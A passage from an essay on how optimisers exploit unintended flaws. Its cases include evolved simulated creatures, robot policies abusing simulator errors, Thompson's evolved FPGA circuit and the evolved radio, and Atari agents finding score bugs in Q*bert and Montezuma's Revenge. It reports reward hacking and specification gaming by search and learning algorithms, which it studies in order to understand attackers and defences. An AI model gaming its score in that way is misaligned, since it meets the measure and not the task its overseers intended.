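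Before Sims's experiments, nobody seems to have written down that a simulated swimmer could gain speed by twitching a small part of its body. A numerical analyst could have worked it out, but had no reason to try. Someone who simulates a bridge wants it to behave sensibly, and shortens the time step if the energy starts to climb. But an evolutionary search selects for motions that make the error as large as possible, without anyone intending it, because the error raises the score.

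So the error was standard textbook material, though the way to exploit it was not. How much this supports the argument about attackers depends on what the defender was checking. Someone who tries to list in advance every movement that gives an advantage will probably miss the twitching. But the simulator could compare, at every step, a creature's gain in energy with the work done by its muscles and by outside forces such as gravity. Any surplus would have to be an error, whichever movement caused it. This check would have caught the swimmers, and very likely the vibrating robots too, without anyone having to foresee how they would move.

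Checking for violations of a conservation law would not have caught the falling towers, which obeyed the laws of physics, or the box surfing, where the extra force was an official part of the game. Most software that people attack also has no such law to check against. A web server, for example, has no quantity that must stay constant however visitors use it, so its defenders more often have to rely on lists of known flaws.

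### Training real robots in simulation

Engineers now also use these simulators to train real robots. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that a robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable walk, which would take months on real hardware and wear it out. Nearly all current research on walking robots therefore starts in simulation.

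Exploits are still a recognised danger. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by "abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". They measure the damage as the performance gap,

G = |J_sim − J_real|

where J is the total reward that the policy can expect, counting later rewards for less. A policy like Sims's twitching swimmers would have a high J_sim and a low J_real.

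A large gap between simulated and real performance doesn't prove that the policy exploited anything, though. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that learned a backflip in a simplified simulation. The real robot didn't rotate far enough and landed on its back, because the simplified model left out how stretching out the legs makes a body harder to spin. The policy benefited from that omission, but it may just have learned the obvious way to do a backflip when legs weigh nothing. After further training in a fuller simulation, which included delays and realistic motors, the robot completed the flip.

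Aljalbout and colleagues list several common defences. In domain randomisation, engineers vary properties such as friction and mass during training, so that a policy can't rely on one exact value. Other methods use measurements from real robots to correct the simulator, or mix simulated and real experience. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) proposes disturbing the forces at the joints.

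Randomisation can't remove an exploit that relies on an error shared by every version of the simulator. Euler's method adds energy to a spring whatever its mass and stiffness, so varying those properties changes the size of the reward for twitching but never removes it.

Policies trained in simulation still often work on real robots. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with no further training. It followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's own controller and recovered better from large disturbances. A policy that depended heavily on free energy from simulator errors would probably not have performed so well. Testing on hardware exposes exploits that work only in the simulator, including those that nobody thought to look for.

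*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, separates errors in the simulated physics from errors in the test of success. To fix the second kind, it recommends checking which simulated successes also succeed in reality, then redefining success and relabelling the data. Krcah's pole-vaulters exploited an error of the second kind, so a more accurate physics engine would not have stopped them.

Many researchers compare robot policies only in simulation, where the old collision errors can still decide the result. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a robot puts a can into a basket. In one attempt, the robot placed the can correctly and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

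Zhou and colleagues traced such ejections to PhysX, a physics engine made by Nvidia. Its collision code did not count triangles below a fixed size as proper triangles, and small pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below that size. PhysX then computed a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the wall, although in the episodes they traced the two surfaces were about 15 millimetres apart. Removing that overlap in one 4-millisecond step takes a speed of about 5.4 metres per second, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.36 metres per second.

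A later version of PhysX has a much smaller threshold. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the positions from 20 false contacts, it produced none of them. They also tried limiting the speed at which PhysX pushes objects apart. A strict enough limit stopped the ejections in a test without a robot, but leaving a limit on throughout new attempts had side effects, including a drop in one model's success rate on a different basket task from 87.5% to 50%.

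In this case the error mostly caused failures in attempts that should have succeeded, and nobody had trained a policy to exploit it. But it sometimes occurred in successful attempts too, since an ejected can may land back in the basket. Nvidia's documentation already warned that objects created overlapping may separate violently. More than thirty years after Sims's jumpers, engineers still find new instances of this well-known kind of failure in widely used software.

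Some researchers now replace a simulator's hand-written equations with a neural network trained to predict how a robot will move. An engineer can't inspect such a simulator for a bad integration method or a careless threshold, and measuring its accuracy may not reveal its flaws either. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested policies trained inside different learned simulators by running them in a separate physics model. Every simulator trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. In the larger of two comparisons, which covered nineteen simulators, ranking them by short-range prediction error partly reversed their order by walking performance, so some of the more accurate ones produced worse walkers.

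The researchers consider their main tests inconclusive, and a policy can fail without having exploited anything. Still, average accuracy is poor protection against exploits because it measures errors over the movements in the recorded data, and an optimizer may settle on movements that are rare in that data or missing from it.

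## Evolved circuits that used unintended electrical effects

A search that tests its candidates on real equipment can exploit anything the engineers' abstraction leaves out, though it can't exploit a simulator's errors. A logic gate on a digital chip is a small group of transistors whose behaviour depends partly on temperature, supply voltage and the activity of nearby gates. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure such a chip, scored each candidate by measuring the chip itself, and obtained a circuit that worked but did not operate as a logic circuit.

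### Telling two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose cells a computer can configure and connect by writing to the chip's memory. He used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and let the algorithm configure a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours logically or pass them straight through. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described a candidate circuit. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any such string.

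The circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) received a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). It had to hold its output at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

Many people thought this couldn't be done. Thompson supplied no clock, which would have made the task easy by letting a circuit count the ticks in each cycle, and no capacitors or resistors outside the chip that could act as a timer. Each cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while the high half of a 1 kHz cycle lasts 500,000 nanoseconds. A simple chain would need more than 100,000 cells to delay a signal that long, and the algorithm had 100.

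The algorithm began with 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49, favouring higher-ranked parents and making an average of 2.7 mutations in each string. To test a candidate, a computer loaded it into the chip and fed it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

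|k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings)|

Thompson adjusted the constants k₁ and k₂, which differ by less than 1%, so that a circuit connecting the input directly to the output would score zero. Such a circuit has the same average voltage for both tones, but the integrator measured the two tones slightly differently. With equal constants, this useless circuit got a small positive score, and the search got stuck on it.

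He had also tried a score that registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, but those experiments failed. Scoring by average voltage rewarded very small improvements, and it also rewarded voltages halfway between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in a logic diagram.

At five seconds per test, testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations takes about two weeks. The whole run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. An oscilloscope, which graphs voltage over time, showed how the best circuit changed.

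| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 volts | Steady 5 volts |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low, apart from rare spikes | High, apart from rare spikes |
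| 4,100 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |

The outputs for the two tones changed places between generations 1,400 and 2,800, which didn't affect the score because it measured only the size of the difference between them. Even the copying circuit of generation 220 was not a proper digital circuit. Its output had a ripple faster than the chip could switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage wobbled slightly below the normal high level. Thompson wrote that by generation 2,550 the waveforms would have seemed "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

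### Why gates in a loop stop behaving as logic

A logic gate is an amplifier with very high gain, so a small change at its input drives its output nearly all the way to 0 or 5 volts, where it stays. Switching takes a few nanoseconds, during which the output passes through intermediate voltages. A clock makes the circuit wait between steps until the outputs have settled, so engineers can ignore the intermediate voltages and reason only about ones and zeros.

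Now connect the output of an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, to its own input. In logic this gives x = NOT x, which has no solution. A real inverter still has to do something, and it may settle at an intermediate voltage. A ring containing a larger odd number of inverters will usually oscillate. A change has to travel round the ring twice before every gate returns to its original state, so with N inverters that each take a time τ, the period is

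T = 2Nτ

The output of a ring of five inverters, each with a delay of 5 nanoseconds, would repeat every 50 nanoseconds, or 20 million times a second. The logic diagram shows the number of inverters but not their delay, which varies with temperature, supply voltage and small differences in manufacture.

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) measured how much the same circuit's behavior varies between chips of the same model. They designed an oscillator by hand, as a chain through 96 blocks of cells, and loaded it into four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

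Digital designers avoid feedback loops that run without a clock or some other form of coordination. Thompson explains that designing without such rules would mean solving equations for the interactions between every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the circuit. Nobody can do this in practice, so engineers divide a system into parts they can understand separately and restrict how those parts affect each other. An evolutionary algorithm that measures a real chip doesn't need the equations or the restrictions, because the measured output already includes every physical effect and the algorithm keeps whatever raises the score.

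An earlier experiment by Thompson shows the difference that real hardware makes. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) reports that he evolved a slow oscillator in a simulation of 100 gates with delays of about a nanosecond. It reached about 4 kHz by combining two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, which produce a beat at the difference between them. For example, oscillations at 50 MHz and 50.004 MHz would produce a 4 kHz beat. This method relied only on gate delays, which Thompson had put into the simulation, whereas the tone circuit relied on something that nobody had simulated.

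### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson first traced every path through the finished circuit that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program restored the cell. The automatic tests missed the very small effects of some cells, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to look for rare spikes.

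The circuit depended on 32 cells, some of which had no path to the output. Holding one of these, in the top left corner, at a constant value caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit. None of that cell's neighbours used its result, though two working signals did pass through it. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might act through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic fields.

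He also varied the temperature. During the run, the chip's case had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C. At 31.2°C the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for every tone he tried above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every tone below 1.6 kHz, so it separated 1 kHz from 10 kHz by a wide margin. He warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. When the chip was hot, the output for 10 kHz occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment. When it was cold, the output for 1 kHz briefly jumped to 5 volts.

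Thompson then loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another of the 50 came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population had recovered completely. When he moved this population back to the original region, the best circuit again got worse, but another worked perfectly.

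### What the later analysis explained

By 1999, Thompson and Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, had worked out much of how the circuit operated. They first drew it as a logic diagram, as if every cell were an ordinary gate. The diagram described the circuit well whenever the circuit's input was high. An AND gate with a 0 at one input outputs 0 whatever its other input is, and a series of gates like this broke every feedback loop in the first two of the circuit's three parts. Those two parts stopped changing within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. The third part, a loop that held the output steady, didn't change either.

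The output switched only just after the input fell, and it reached the correct value within 200 nanoseconds. Even after a single pulse, the circuit responded differently depending on whether the input had been high for 50 or 500 microseconds, although nothing in the circuit seemed to have changed while the input was high.

The researchers searched for hidden activity in several ways. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. They configured two spare cells to catch pulses too short to see from outside, and caught none. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. They also ruled out beats between fast oscillations, heat produced by the circuit itself, and metastability, in which a component hovers between 0 and 1.

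They then searched the run for the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its parent's output always oscillated at the lower one. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use. An engineer comparing the diagrams would therefore have missed the step that made the whole circuit possible.

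Thompson and Layzell concluded that the length of the pulse slightly changes the state in which the first part of the circuit restarts. When the input falls, that part begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ between short and long pulses. The other two parts turn this difference into a steady output, a process Thompson and Layzell understood well enough to simulate.

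The simulation also helped explain the unconnected cells. The second stage depends on precise delays in the signals from the first part to the other two, and all the unconnected cells lie on or beside those signals' paths. Changing the delays in the simulation had a similar effect to tampering with the cells, so the cells apparently fine-tune the delays.

They never identified what stores the length of the pulse. Their best guess was parasitic capacitance, meaning that a part of the chip not meant to hold charge slowly charges or discharges while the input is high. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) still describes this only as a possibility.

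### Corrections to the popular story

Popular accounts often make the circuit more mysterious and more fragile than it was. In 2001, a discussion on the technology site Slashdot included the line that "Thompson cannot explain exactly how the chip works". This was strictly true, but by then he could explain most of it. Discover magazine reported that Inman Harvey, whose theory guided Thompson's choice of mutation rate, thought nobody could analyse how evolved robots work. Robots may be harder to analyse, but the tone circuit was about as strange as evolved electronics gets, and two people made a lot of progress in understanding it. They also thought it very unlikely that the circuit would suddenly misbehave after a long time, because each high input resets it to the same logic state.

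The circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10°C, the same range that the population had experienced during the run, and deteriorated gradually outside it. This range is small by conventional standards, as Layzell notes, but Lehman and colleagues overstate the limitation when they write that the circuit worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab".

When Thompson and Layzell tried the circuit on a second chip of the same type, it still worked, but less well. Another common version of the story, in which it failed completely on any other chip, is therefore wrong. The 7% figure comes from moving the circuit within the original chip, so it doesn't measure how much worse the circuit performed on the second one.

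A magazine article reposted on swisswuff.ch as *Creatures from primordial silicone* describes the task as seemingly impossible for a human designer, but that was true only under Thompson's restrictions. He believed that a person would need considerably more silicon for the same job, but added that "genius designers" could always challenge such claims.

### The evolved radio

Nobody could attach test equipment to the individual cells inside an FPGA, so Layzell built a better tool for studying evolved circuits. His "evolvable motherboard" is a circuit board on which a computer controls the connections between plug-in components. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) reports that it had about 1,500 switches, which the computer could set in less than a millisecond.

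Bird and Layzell describe an experiment to evolve a steady 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors on this board. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted to see whether evolution could produce an oscillator without them.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, and the search couldn't get started because there was nothing to reward. He therefore rewarded the strength of any output signal, including noise. The score was

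a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz

a if f is 60 Hz or below

Here, a is the average strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, f_target is the 25 kHz target, and k is a constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds. A steady signal at 25 kHz gets the full frequency bonus, and one at 20 kHz gets 80% of it. If the highest frequency is twice the lowest, the bonus is halved.

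The 60 Hz limit was there because mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz in Britain, causes a hum in nearby circuits. Without the limit, a circuit that merely picked up this hum might have earned credit for oscillating.

Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing a signal of at least 100 millivolts with a frequency within 1% of the target. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency. How they worked is still largely unclear. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the circuit didn't oscillate.

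Some other circuits scored well without being stable oscillators. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of a test to produce a good score.

The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the radio's aerial. They led to a switch that was off. A circuit diagram treats an off switch as a gap, but the real switch had a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the input sensitive enough to pick up very weak signals. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone moved a hand close to the board, and it stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

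The researchers had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from the room, and their 60 Hz limit excluded the one they expected, from the mains. It did not exclude signals at higher frequencies. They had also rewarded circuits for amplifying noise, to help the search get started, and this reward favoured circuits that could amplify a weak radio signal.

Some circuits in Layzell's earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope he used to observe them was plugged in, because a tiny current flowed through it to earth. He confirmed this by adding a matching resistance to a simulation, which made the simulated circuit work.

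A few oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and filters. They didn't depend on the iron for power or need it to be on, because they worked whether the iron was plugged in or not once the computer reloaded them. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. They apparently needed some initial condition, such as a small charge left by one particular switching sequence, and unplugging the iron caused a disturbance large enough to upset it.

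### Replications on modern chips

Few people repeated Thompson's work for the next two decades, partly because Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 series of chips. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did, but manufacturers later kept this secret and encrypted the configuration files, so researchers could no longer mutate them sensibly. This changed after reverse engineers presented the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, at a hackers' conference in Hamburg in 2015.

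Whitley and colleagues used the iCE40 to evolve an oscillator without a clock. A microcontroller counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the desired count and n the actual one. The winning circuit's output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals. Each recovery from a dip counted as a pulse, so the circuit could reach the right total without oscillating regularly. Later measurements were off by as much as 100 Hz.

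They then loaded this circuit into three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. After cooling to 7°C, the circuit didn't work until it had warmed up for several minutes. So an evolved circuit can fail outright on another chip, as in the popular story, but the clearest example is this oscillator, not Thompson's tone circuit.

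A year later, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) reported in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* that they had adapted Thompson's tone experiment itself to the iCE40 and evolved a working tone discriminator. Their equipment could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often as previous approaches. This confirms that the task is possible on a very different chip, though a circuit could do it without the mysterious timing effect in Thompson's circuit.

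Thompson's task doesn't require a digital chip. *Evolution in Materio* describes a discriminator for 100 Hz and 5 kHz tones that researchers evolved in a physical material, though some of their attempts failed.

Other researchers now use unclocked logic deliberately. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) builds on reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a random network unchanged and train only a simple model on its output. The researchers also evolved the function of each gate in the network, and set out to show that this improves performance within hours or days. Their chip, from the Xilinx Zynq family, lets a computer change a gate's function directly. Previously, engineers had to compile a new configuration file for every such change, which could take hours or days.

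### How new the effects were

Thompson is an imperfect example of a surprised experimenter, because he wanted the search to use the chip's physics. He argued that the point of evolving circuits on real hardware was to let the silicon behave freely, and he deliberately left out the clock that would have kept the gates behaving as logic. The particular circuit surprised him, and the later analysis astonished him and Layzell, but he had expected something like it. The chip's designers, who had intended the cells as logic gates, were the ones whose description failed.

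Those designers also knew that gates can misbehave in unclocked loops, which is why digital design has rules against such loops. The rules meet the standard proposed earlier for a known class, since engineers can learn from them what to look for. Most of the other effects meet it too. Electronics engineers had long known about radio interference, the influence of measuring instruments, and stray capacitance. In January 1998, Layzell wrote that evolved hardware could exploit differences in gate delay, the closeness of two components, and fluctuations in the power supply. Attackers have used similar physical effects in side-channel attacks on computers.

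In 1958, decades before the evolved radio, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated devices that could develop a sense he hadn't designed. They grew threads of iron between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with extra current, which let more threads grow. In about half a day, he trained one device to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and Layzell knew of no other device before the evolved radio that had developed a new sensor in a comparable way.

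The mechanism that stores the pulse length in Thompson's circuit is the best candidate for something new. It may be ordinary stray capacitance, in which case only its use was new. But while the mechanism remains unknown, nobody can say with confidence which known class it belongs to. This gives premise 2 some support, though much less than popular accounts of the circuit suggest.

The circuits are better evidence that a correct description can leave out the part of a system that matters. Bird and colleagues compare a search in simulation to making new words from a fixed alphabet, and a search on real hardware to adding letters to that alphabet. People who write a simulation include only the interactions they consider relevant, so candidate circuits can't use any others. No programmer would have included the radio signals from the computer on the next desk or the mains lead of a soldering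 iron.

A defender who can't list such effects can still restrict the system so that they don't matter. A rule against unclocked loops would have rejected Thompson's circuit without anyone having to understand its timing. Testing in another room, with the oscilloscope unplugged, would have exposed several of Layzell's circuits. These are broad checks, like comparing a simulated creature's gain in energy with the work it has done. But they work best for engineers who want a reliable product, whereas an attacker can use an exploit that works only on the target machine.

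Such an attacker would still need a way to find the exploit. Thompson's search made about 250,000 measurements on the actual chip, and its score rose even for improvements too small to be useful on their own. Many attackers can't experiment on their target so freely, and learn only whether an attempt succeeded. Thompson's experiments failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold.

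## Game bugs found by learning agents and by human players

Old video games let us compare the bugs that people find with those that learning agents find. Players have hunted for bugs in these games since the 1980s, and researchers now train learning agents on them. We can't tell whether a person would have found the same circuit as Thompson's evolutionary algorithm, because nobody has spent years competing with it on his chip. The game comparison directly tests premise 4, that human attackers seldom find the flaws that broad search finds, although a game is an easier target than most systems worth attacking.

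### The blinking pyramid

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while dodging enemies such as the snake Coily. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on the Atari 2600 version and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, rather than reinforcement learning in the narrow sense.

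Each agent was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which we can write together as θ. In every iteration the algorithm made 798 altered copies of the form θ + σε, where ε is random noise and σ sets its size. Each copy played one game. The algorithm sorted the copies by score and moved θ towards the best 50:

θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

The weights w fall from about 8% for the best copy to about 0.02% for the fiftieth. They depend only on the order of the scores, so a copy that wins by a million points gets the same weight as one that wins by ten. A single lucky game therefore has a limited effect on θ, and the search learns an exploit only if it keeps putting copies near the top.

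Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three training runs for each game. One of the resulting policies finished the first level of Q\*bert and then hopped about seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out.

The trick was unreliable, since the same network scored low in 22 of the 30 games the researchers tested it in. The games differed only in the number of do-nothing moves at the start, which was random and at most 30, so the exploit seems to have depended on fine timing. Policies from the other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, which suggests that they never learned the trick. Three runs of OpenAI's rival evolution strategy didn't get above 13,000.

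Chrabaszcz and colleagues also describe a policy that stopped progressing through the level. The agent waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat this indefinitely.

### What players already knew

BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have uncovered these tricks. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the blinking pyramid didn't look right and that he doubted the arcade version would do the same, but he didn't know the Atari version's code. Dave Hampton, whom Pixelated Arcade's *Q\*bert* credits with programming the Atari version, would have been a better person to ask.

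Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they didn't know the cause. Many players suspected the emulator, the program that imitates an Atari console on a modern computer. One commenter under Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) pointed out that most fans had "played the 2600 version of Q\*Bert to death" without seeing anything like it.

But the bug was in the game. About four weeks after the news, a player called gsampson35 wrote in an AtariAge forum discussion started by mckafka99 (2018) that he had reproduced it on his own console. He copied the agent's pattern and, when the level ended, paused for a split second before moving. According to Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a fan-made list of the game's bugs, the pause matters because without it a red Coily appears and the next round starts normally.

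Some players had apparently seen the bug long before. In the same discussion, a user called FujiSkunk wrote that it had happened to him often enough that he knew it was a bug. He linked it to moving the joystick while the game was counting up the end-of-level bonus. He usually died before he could use it, and he didn't think he had ever noticed the extra points. In another discussion, started by LS650 (2018), a player remembered seeing the blinking pyramid once on a real console.

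Both players wrote after the news, and their memories of a childhood game may not be reliable. Neither pointed to an earlier written description, so the bug was probably undocumented. If they remembered correctly, though, people had already reached this part of the game. The search added persistence, because it carried whatever raised the score into the next iteration, whereas FujiSkunk had no easy way to repeat the accident.

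The baiting trick looks even less original. Atari Compendium's list credits Tom E. Swingle with a trick in which the player jumps off the right of the pyramid's top cube with Coily close behind. The player loses no life and can push the score past 100,000 without leaving the first pyramid. The list describes the Freiburg agent's trick as similar, but with a jump to the left. According to the list, the agent loses no life either, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that it lost one and won it back. The list has no dates, so it can't prove that Swingle was first.

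Players also knew an exploit that the agent apparently missed. A well-timed jump takes Q\*bert through an enemy, and a player who masters the timing is hard to kill.

In July 2020, a forum user called ChildOfCv worked out a possible cause of the blinking pyramid from how the game uses memory. The game keeps a list of horizontal positions for objects on the pyramid, with one entry per row, and the byte after the list is the timer for the end-of-level bonus. Coily sometimes moves two squares at once, because the end of a level can reset his animation after he has chosen a move, which makes him choose again. If he does this from the row above the bottom, he lands in a row that doesn't exist. The game then keeps writing his position into the timer, so the timer never reaches zero and the level can't end.

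ChildOfCv called this just a theory and hadn't tested it. If it is right, the bug is a new instance of a very old class, the out-of-bounds write, like the buffer overflows that GenProg repaired.

### Keys and treasure in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a maze of rooms to collect keys and treasure. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, calculated that random moves earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. To get around this, they recorded one good game and started their reinforcement learner near the end of it. When at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score, they moved the starting point back a little, repeating this until the agent could play from the beginning.

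The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the recording. Partway through, it picked up a key that had reappeared after a long enough wait, which let it take a different route from the demonstrator. *atari reset*, a copy of the experiment's code, describes this as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator", but in their paper Salimans and Chen call it a feature of the game that they hadn't known about. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) also says it isn't a bug, since some levels can't be finished without using the first room's key more than once.

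This case therefore shouldn't count as an exploit. It surprised two researchers who described themselves as novice players. They had needed a tool for rewinding the game to reach a score less than a tenth of what experts report.

*Go-Explore* (2019) describes an algorithm that stores the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and makes random moves from there. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm exploited a bug known as the treasure room curse. The treasure room comes at the end of a level, and its floor normally drops the player into the next one. According to Atari Compendium's *MONTEZUMA'S REVENGE*, a player who keeps pushing against the right-hand side until the music stops won't fall, and can then collect treasure forever but never leave. The same page credits the discovery to a human player, Enrique Rodriguez.

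The search found a real bug in most of the runs that got far enough. This gives some support to premise 3, that broad search routinely finds flaws. It also counts against the idea that people don't find them, because a person had also found this one.

The emulator did have faults, but they hindered the agents. *First return, then explore* (2020), which describes a later version of the same algorithm, reports that the game's score returns to zero when it passes one million. The software that connected agents to the game counted this as a penalty of a million points. No earlier agent had scored highly enough to reveal the problem, though the human record was 1.2 million. Another fault stopped an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level. A search driven by the score learns to avoid bugs like these, so it may not make them easier to notice.

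The strongest evidence for a machine's discovery in this game comes from a recent search by Mhammedi and Cohan. The search runs many copies of the game, makes between 3 and 20 random moves in each, and replaces the copies in which the explorer has died with duplicates of the best survivor. It doesn't train a neural network to play while it explores. The best survivor is the one with the highest score, with ties going to the one whose screen looks least familiar. When the researchers chose survivors at random instead, the search never finished the first level.

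The search found what Mhammedi and Cohan call a "previously undocumented" bug in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. The explorer jumps left from a rope and hits the platform where the skull patrols. If the explorer is carrying a key, the key disappears and the score goes up, which normally happens only when a player opens a door. Because the key in the first room comes back, an agent can repeat this forever. The researchers had to write a check that compared images of the room, recognised the jump and treated the explorer as dead.

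Nobody seems to have described this bug in the four decades since the game came out. An undocumented bug may still be known to players, as the replies about Q\*bert show, and it may belong to a familiar class of bugs. Mhammedi and Cohan don't explain the cause, but treating one kind of contact as another would be an ordinary programming error, even if no one had noticed this particular one.

### Agents built to test games

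All these experiments measured success by the score, so a missing wall or a frozen enemy would have registered only if it changed the number of points. Game companies also want to find faults that don't affect the score, which requires other checks. For Wuji, a testing system presented in 2019, Zheng and colleagues first studied 1,349 bugs from four commercial games. They used these bugs to design four automatic checks, including one for crashes and one for players getting stuck.

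Wuji combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm, and rewards agents both for making progress and for reaching new situations. An agent rewarded only for winning tends to repeat the same safe route, while one that moves at random may never get past the first difficult fight to reach the bugs behind it. In two commercial games, Wuji found three bugs unknown to the developers, who then confirmed them.

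Random testing sometimes competes well with learning agents. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention research in which simple random search did better on some Atari games than carefully designed learning algorithms. More importantly for premise 4, players may find a bug that a game's developers missed, so an agent that finds such a bug has not shown that it can find what a large and determined crowd of players would miss.

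### Running new code in Super Mario World

Speedrunners try to finish games as fast as possible, and many look for bugs that let them skip parts of a game. Some have used only the buttons on ordinary controllers to make *Super Mario World*, a 1990 Super Nintendo game, run their own programs. In one well-known version of this exploit, the player rides Yoshi, a dinosaur that catches things with its tongue and eats them.

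1. Yoshi catches something edible. The game records only which of its numbered object slots the thing occupies, not what it is.
2. Before Yoshi swallows, the player makes that object disappear and a Chargin' Chuck load into the same slot. A Chargin' Chuck is an enemy in American football gear that Yoshi can't normally eat.
3. Yoshi swallows the Chuck, and the game treats it as a power-up. The game uses the Chuck's identification number to look up which routine to run, but the table covers only real power-ups. It reads past the end of the table and takes the bytes there as an address.
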